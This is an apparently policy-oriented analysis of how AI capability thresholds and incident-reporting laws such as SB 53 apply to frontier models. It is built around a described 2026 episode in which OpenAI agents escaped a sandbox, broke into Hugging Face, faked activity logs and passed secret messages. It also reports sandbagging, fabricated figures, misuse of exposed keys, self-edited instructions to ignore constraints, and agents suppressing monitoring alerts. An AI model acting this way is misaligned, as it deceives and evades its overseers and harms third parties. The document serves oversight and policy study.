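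The suite also had too few difficult tasks. METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Both 71 and 270 hours are far above 16 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

It nevertheless judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which requires fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That conclusion seems right, because fully automated research was a long way off, but the long-term trend is least reliable as evidence when a new model departs from it.

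A closer threshold would have been much harder to apply. If a law had imposed a duty at a time horizon of 40 hours, Sol would have been below the line on METR's standard method and above it on either of the others. A rule that uses a test score therefore has to specify how to count cheating, or the evaluator will decide whether the duty applies.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

Software tests cannot show whether AI research has sped up, so the developers have turned to their own records. In September 2026 they made three claims that at first seem to conflict. OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, then said five days later that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

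OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of its evidence is about how heavily staff use agents. By mid-August, the research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

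An intern is a lower bar than the mid-career research engineer in OpenAI's High threshold, so OpenAI could have an AI that works at an intern's level without having crossed that threshold. The company also expects overall progress to speed up less than one might infer from its figures on agent use, because the work that agents cannot do will become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the model does most of the work at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", while a person gives a general instruction and oversees it. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent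 in August, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26 percent figure is too high. The increase since February is more reliable, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures.

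Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and that the model remained far from substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic made this finding itself and described outside testing as consistent with it.

| Claim | What it measures | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
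| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Ability to do well-defined tasks under human direction | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Share of the work that Claude mostly does itself | Anthropic, with its own models |
| No sustained twofold acceleration at Anthropic | Pace of progress, and AI's part in it | Anthropic |

Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. If it did its 26 percent instantly and sped up nothing else, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, so the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. They might, since AI at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research. This calculation treats the index as a share of working time, which is only roughly right,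 and ignores any wait for computing power. But it shows that the index alone is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

#### How close to double?

METR has since studied directly how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

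Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Adding recent unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Even an agreed figure for the pace would not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without AI's help. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would be running at 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. With a new rate of 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2. On this simple way of dividing the credit, METR's evidence is compatible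 with the requirement being met or not met.

Informed people have disagreed about whether a threshold was crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

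Anthropic also had doubts. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The September finding may therefore be literally true, but the public documents didn't show how narrow the margin was.

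Outsiders still cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

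#### Earlier staff surveys

Anthropic used to rely more on surveying its staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it showed little about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to answer similar surveys accurately.

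The gap between self-reports and measured progress has since widened. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were accurate and progress depended only on staff effort, the company's models would be improving much faster than twice the old rate. Either the staff overestimate the effect, or something else, such as computing power, limits the pace, or both.

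### Testing whether a model can copy itself

Self-replication is easier to test in parts than as a whole, because a full test would mean letting a model operate freely on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, uses controlled tasks that simulate parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power. Models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The Institute cautions that the tests are simplified and that a model would be unlikely to succeed at replicating itself under real-world conditions.

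A model's chance of replicating depends heavily on the conditions, including how many tries it gets. If replication takes five steps and the model has a 60 percent chance of success on each try, it completes all five about 8 percent of the time with one try per step (0.6<sup>5</sup>), and about 72 percent of the time with three independent tries per step. In the real world, the number of tries could depend on whether a cloud company notices a failed attempt and closes the model's account. Success rates on separate tasks are good evidence that models are getting better at the components of replication, but weak evidence about the threshold OpenAI describes in its research category, which also includes resisting shutdown and causing severe harm.

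### When a model fails a test

When a model fails a test, evaluators normally take this as a sign that it lacks the ability being tested. That inference is unsafe if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research gave several models arithmetic problems and a document indicating that scoring above 50 percent would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34 percent right under these conditions, compared with 99 percent when it had a reason to do well. The result shows that a model can sandbag, but because the researchers set up the incentive, it does not show how often models do so in ordinary tests.

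To hold back only in tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it can change how a model behaves even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

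Anthropic has tested whether awareness of being tested affects its results by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehavior then increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, while results on other tests changed little. This is mildly reassuring, although the experiment examined the model's behavior rather than the limits of its capabilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that its models may have stronger covert capabilities.

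METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR took some comfort from these fairly open lapses because they suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer lapses, since that model might have learned to evade detection rather than become safer.

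Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold is harder than showing that it has. One honest success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may come from inability, poor elicitation or sandbagging, which means deliberately holding back. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability passes their test 90 percent of the time if it tries. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a model with the ability would hold back, the chance after a failure is more than 8 percent. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model held back in all of them.

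The advantage of "crossed" depends on the model having succeeded legitimately, which was the difficulty with Sol. The advantage is also smaller when the threshold is a rate of progress, because no single achievement by a model can show that AI has doubled the pace of research at a company.

### Findings of "cannot rule out"

Developers who cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can announce this and apply the safeguards as if it had. Such a precautionary finding describes the state of the evidence and does not establish that the model has the ability.

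The defense of these findings is that a developer who is wrong has only paid for some unnecessary security, while one who waits for proof may let a dangerous model harm other people. A precaution is worth taking when the probability that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. With invented figures, a $10 million security upgrade that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 percent. A pause that costs $500 million and prevents the same loss is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50 percent.

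OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports the claim that precautions can cause little disruption. On August 7, acting on preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2 percent. By September 1, when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the restrictions had been in place for more than three weeks.

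The same figures make the "safe" half of the defense less certain. Researchers moved much of their work to models that the new restrictions did not cover. That shift is safe if the danger is confined to Astra, but not if the other models have some of the same abilities or gain them through the extra training. Compute totals also don't show how much delays hurt particular projects.

Precautionary findings are also less informative to the public than they appear. As tests saturate, a developer will be able to rule out fewer abilities, whether because its models are stronger or because its tests are worse. If it then treats every new model as over the threshold, the finding no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention.

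Caution is also much easier for a developer when crossing a threshold requires tighter security than when it requires a halt to development, as OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement does. A developer facing a halt has a reason to interpret the same doubt as "not crossed". METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. That would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which counted doubt toward the threshold, but it is not enough under the current version.

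## Which behaviours count as a reportable event?

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require that death, injury or catastrophic damage has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer and requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that only this fourth category might have required OpenAI to report the intrusion into Hugging Face.

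The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives the category four elements:

1. The model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The way it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer has to report only if all four elements are present, which makes the category narrower than any one element would alone. If a lawyer gives each element a 70 percent chance of being met, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24 percent.

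The category covers models that no customer has used. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a report has to note whether the incident involved internal use. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably large enough to count as a frontier model.

### Deceiving the developer

SB 53 defines "deploy" and "property" but not "deceptive techniques". On one reading, a model deceives someone only if it intends that person to believe something false, and researchers have no agreed way to establish what a model intends. On another, a technique is deceptive if it would mislead a competent person who relied on it, whatever was going on inside the model. The second reading seems better suited to a reporting law because officials could apply it from the records alone, and because "techniques"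 suggests methods rather than motives.

On August 26, after Arnold and Llerena published their analysis, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That evidence makes a considerable difference to the first element. A false log entry misleads anyone who relies on the log about what happened, whereas handing in stolen answers might just be cheating on a test. Faking the logs is therefore deception on the second reading. Even on the first, people normally infer an intention to deceive from acts like this.

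The law requires deception of the developer, and some doubt remains about whom the agents were deceiving. They were trying to pass a test, so they may have faked the records to get past an automatic scorer, without considering OpenAI's security staff. But OpenAI used the scorer to measure what its models could do, so misleading it arguably misled OpenAI too. The first element now looks more likely than not to be met.

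The second element seems easier to meet, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet, but the law requires the model to use the deception to subvert the controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages. An intruder can exploit a flaw like that without deceiving anybody, so the escape may not be enough. The faked logs fit better, because the law also covers monitoring, and falsifying a log directly subverts it.

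Because the definition links deception to control, a model that openly broke through every barrier and left accurate records of how it did so would arguably never meet it. Yet that model could get as far as a deceptive one and be as hard to stop.

### The evaluation exclusion

The intrusion began during a test, and commentators disagree about whether this exempts it from the law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. The test, built on the ExploitGym benchmark, was meant to bring out hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, it was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company.

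The disagreement is about what "this behavior" refers to. Grammatically, it refers to the behavior the category has just described, deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so on this reading the exclusion doesn't apply.

KQED's reading has some merit. OpenAI had asked the models to exploit software, and they left the sandbox by doing so. If "this behavior" means hacking in general, the test was designed to elicit it. But the exclusion would then cover any hacking during a hacking test, including an attack on a stranger's servers, which legislators probably didn't want. KQED's summary of the law also mentions only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and leaves out deception, the only category the exclusion applies to.

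The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers design tests to provoke misbehaviour in their models so they can study it. If they had to report each instance to the state, the most careful developer would file the most reports, and some companies might respond by testing less.

SB 53's exclusion for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit is hard to apply when a model does more than the evaluation asked. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went further and built a multistep route to the wider internet. The challenge was designed to elicit the escape, but whether it was also designed to elicit the extra steps depends on how broadly one describes it, and SB 53 gives no guidance on that.

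### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered the risk element the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They accepted that autonomous hacking skills make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. If greater ability were enough, almost every new model would meet this element.

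The opposing argument relies on the conduct listed in that same definition. A catastrophic risk must involve a frontier model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In July, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control. The intrusion therefore involved conduct that the definition covers and fell short only in scale.

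How much the missing scale matters depends on what "demonstrates" means. The case for reporting is weak if the event itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, because Hugging Face shut the intruders out. It is much stronger if the event only has to reveal a higher risk than people had assumed. Before July, a regulator might reasonably have assumed that OpenAI could keep its models inside a sandbox, or would notice quickly if it couldn't. Both assumptions were wrong, and the same failures could have let a worse attack through.

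The second reading fits the word better, since evidence can demonstrate a risk without adding to it. But the law also requires the increase to be material and provides no baseline for measuring it. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 before the incident and 1 in 2,000 after it. One official could call the fivefold increase material while another replied that the risk was still tiny, and more facts about July would not settle their disagreement.

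The intrusion was probably reportable if "demonstrates" means "reveals", and probably not otherwise. The August 26 evidence strengthens the case for the first two elements but adds little on the "demonstrates" element.

### The state's answer

California reached its conclusion before that evidence came out. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the incident had not met the threshold. Mission Local's account does not record which element he thought was missing. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but an incident can fall under the deception category whether or not it is a cybersecurity incident.

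The reporting deadline also depends on what counts as discovery, because SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. If the 15 days started on July 20, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, a report would have been due by August 4, about three weeks before METR published its findings. If they started only when someone at OpenAI learned of the faked logs, the deadline would have been later. And if they start only when a developer concludes that the facts meet the definition, a developer that doesn't reach that conclusion has no deadline.

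New York's version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, deals with part of this problem. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it decides that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that already has the facts therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its decision, though it can still dispute whether those facts amount to a critical safety incident.

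Arnold and Llerena see SB 53's reporting rule as circular. Incident reports are meant to give officials the information they need to judge whether a model was deceptive or an incident points to greater danger, but SB 53 requires that judgment before a report is due. The duty this judgment triggers is very light, since the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

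### How the definition narrowed

Earlier bills in both states had wider triggers. The table lists the events that were reportable even if nobody had been harmed, with an estimate of whether each text would have covered the July intrusion.

| Text | Events that counted without harm | Required link to risk | Deadline | Would the July intrusion have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, June 2024 version | Autonomous behavior no user requested; theft or escape of model weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorized use to cause or enable critical harm | Demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
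| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in June 2025 | Autonomous behavior no user requested; theft or escape of weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorized use | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 version | Unauthorized access to weights; deception to subvert controls or monitoring | None | 15 days | Probably, given the faked logs |
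| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | Deception to subvert controls or monitoring | Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 as enacted | Same as SB 53 as enacted | 72 hours | Unclear, had it been in force |

The June version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among its safety incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). New York's first RAISE Act used the same words, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

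Read literally, that phrase covers a coding assistant that corrects a spelling mistake nobody mentioned. The texts excluded such trivial cases by limiting reports to behavior that increased the risk of a catastrophe or gave evidence of an increased risk. Developers could have disputed whether that condition was met too. But OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that these texts didn't cover the incident, because nobody would have needed to show deception. Its agents did something no user had requested, and its controls failed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

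An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, counted deception as a reportable category without requiring a link to risk, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The drafters had replaced a broad description of behavior with one of alarming behavior, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is worth hearing about even if no one can connect it to a catastrophe. That version also counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its systems, so OpenAI might have had to report the intrusion on that ground too.

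The September amendments combined the two filters by keeping the narrow description of the behavior and adding the link to risk that the broader bills had needed. They also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category. Developers no longer had to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including theft, unless it caused death or injury.

The July version of the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law lowered this to more than 50 but dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so the damage must now come from a single incident. A model that caused a series of smaller losses might therefore never reach the threshold.

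#### The reasons on record

SB 53's findings explain why the legislature wanted incident reports. They call timely reporting essential for informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and mention that dangerous capabilities may emerge in frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, describes a system for identifying and mitigating potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. Newsom had similarly agreed, when he vetoed SB 1047, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted its rules to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

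The recorded reason for narrowing the trigger is much less detailed. According to the September analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and the changes included limiting some incident categories to actual harm.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final votes, reproduces a letter from three business groups: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. On incident reporting, the groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for what could be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

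These are reasonable objections to a deadline and a penalty, but they don't justify telling the state about stolen weights only after someone has been injured. In a passage on whistleblowers, the groups also asked for a bright line, because researchers may disagree about which actions create risk. That is a good argument against vague triggers, but adding "materially increased catastrophic risk" made the wording less clear.

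New York then replaced its broader trigger with California's four categories. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law's findings on incident reporting also closely follow California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* suggests that the change may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

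With a shared definition, a company in an emergency doesn't have to compare three lists, and officials in different states can compare the reports they receive. But an event missing from one state's list is also missing from the others.

A federal bill would restore some of what the states removed. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) keeps a deception category but also counts unauthorized access to weights and loss of control, whether or not they cause harm. The draft is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI announced its role in the July intrusion. That intrusion could reasonably count as loss of control, at least during the days when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

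### Misbehavior that testers provoke

Evaluators often provoke misbehaviour by giving a model a task and an opportunity to break the rules, then running the scenario many times. Each violation is something the model did, but a single one tells evaluators little because they built the situation to produce it. They learn more from how often the model breaks the rules, which measures its propensity to do so.

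A rule can use such a measurement as its trigger. In its risk management framework of August 2025, the developer xAI made deployment conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. That limit is lax, and a model that lies to users will not necessarily try to escape its developer's control. But an outsider with access to the model could check whether it meets the limit, which they could not do with a standard like "materially increased catastrophic risk".

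The UK AI Security Institute produced a more relevant measurement in September 2026. In its simulations, a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra carried out an unrequested cyberattack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Neither result would be a critical safety incident under SB 53, even without the evaluation exclusion, because attacking a simulated bystander does not in itself deceive the developer. Both would be useful in the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers already send to California.

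These figures also show how hard it is to choose a limit. A limit of 10 percent would have stopped Astra but allowed Sol, even though Sol had taken part in the July intrusion. A low rate per run can still make an attack likely over many runs. At 6.3 percent, the chance of at least one attack is about 73 percent in 20 independent runs and more than 99 percent in 100.

Real agents may not act independently either. Mission Local reports that in July around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. A test that runs one agent at a time could miss that kind of spread. A rate from a simulation also can't be applied directly to real work, because the safeguards may differ and the model may recognize the test.

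A propensity limit is therefore best treated as a separate trigger from an observed event. It can give a warning before a model has done anything outside a laboratory, but the warning's reliability depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions in which the model will work. With an event like the one in July, no one has to assume that resemblance, because the model has already behaved that way in the real world.

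### OpenAI's wider definition

The gaps in the state definition became more visible in early September 2026, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI acknowledged on X that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents.

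OpenAI published its reporting standards on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework defines misalignment as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It doesn't require anyone to show deception, harm or a link to catastrophe, and it covers training and testing as well as public use.

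The six cases that OpenAI released at the same time show how much more this definition takes in. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them:

- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such edits.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to hide mistakes or misbehavior from users.
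- A model looking for earnings figures used exposed access keys without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- A model found the answer to a question about the size of lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents working together shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

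Probably none of these would be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Several involve deception, but the models deceived users, and the law counts only deception of the developer. The edited summaries in the first case come closest because they concern the model's constraints, but it would be difficult to show that 27 summaries materially increased catastrophic risk.

They are still worth knowing about. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of the altered Sol summaries to July 9, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Hiding mistakes from users in training is weak evidence that a model would hide a break-in from its developer, but outsiders could have weighed that evidence if OpenAI had published it then.

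Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require the company to notify a third party. A published report covers what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behavior and what it plans to do next, which is more than SB 53 requires.

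The Hugging Face incident, in which a model broke into another company, would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework would clearly have counted it as an event but set no deadline for telling the public, although it sets one for smaller incidents, such as a model uploading a file about lakes. It makes sense to allow more time for complicated cases, since an early account may be wrong or reveal a flaw that someone else could exploit. But a short first notice, with the details to follow, would address most of that concern.

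The framework also lets OpenAI decide whether to publish, and OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so readers cannot tell whether six cases in six months is most of what it found or a small part. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

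## How are such events detected and confirmed?

A developer can only report an event it knows about, so a trigger based on observed events depends on how well the developer watches its models. A computer first has to record what an agent did. Then software or a person has to notice something odd in the record, and somebody has to review it and work out which model was responsible and who was running it. Ideally, people outside the company then check the conclusions. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on July 8, 2026, and outside investigators published their findings seven weeks later, on August 26.

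### Keeping a record

An agent's developer can keep a transcript of the model's written reasoning and tool use. The computers the agent reaches also keep logs of activity such as sign-ins and opened files. Transcripts are more informative because they can show what the agent was trying to do, but usually only the developer has them.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, in which the company describes recovering about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13. Many came from logs the agents had left on an outside sandbox, which Hugging Face matched to its own platform's logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it with openly available AI models. The company was lucky to have the sandbox logs, because without them it would have seen only what happened on its own machines.

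Even the developer's records can be incomplete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, found that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

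### From an alert to a finding

People can't review everything thousands of agents do, so companies use software to pick out what deserves attention. Conventional security tools look for unusual activity on a network. Newer systems use an AI model to read agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception or sabotage. Hugging Face found the intrusion using an AI system that sorts security alerts, after several separate signals turned out to be related.

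OpenAI already had a system of the newer kind. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company described how one of its models reviewed the work of its internal coding agents and sent suspicious cases to people. The review took place after each session ended, which would be too late for an agent that works for several days, as many did in July.

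Limited coverage was a bigger problem. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that it had concentrated its monitoring of the models' reasoning on internal coding and not on research work, which included the hacking test. So OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards in an area that it was also monitoring less.

On July 19, an alert from a conventional security tool led OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. Without that attack, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face.

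An alert also needs a reviewer who understands it and can stop the work. On June 27, staff correctly traced the alert to the test and let the test continue. Reviewers may also get used to false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 agent sessions contain a serious event, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive 9 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms.

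#### OpenAI's monitoring since July

OpenAI now aims to monitor every use of a model that is connected to tools. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and it pages them at any hour about the most severe cases. If staff cannot confirm that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's new system requires 20 percent more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI believes the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what the attack looked like.

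The new monitoring has had its own problems. According to California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, the company reported in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The attorney general also says that OpenAI published research in November finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

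The October finding weakens every later claim that nothing happened, because the person on call can't tell a suppressed alert from a day without incidents. A company can reduce the problem by keeping a second set of logs that its agents can't reach, or by staging harmless test events to check whether the alarms still work. OpenAI's August plan included automated checks that stage such tests.

### Tracing an event to a model

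Hugging Face worked out early that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose system it was when OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face on July 17 whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

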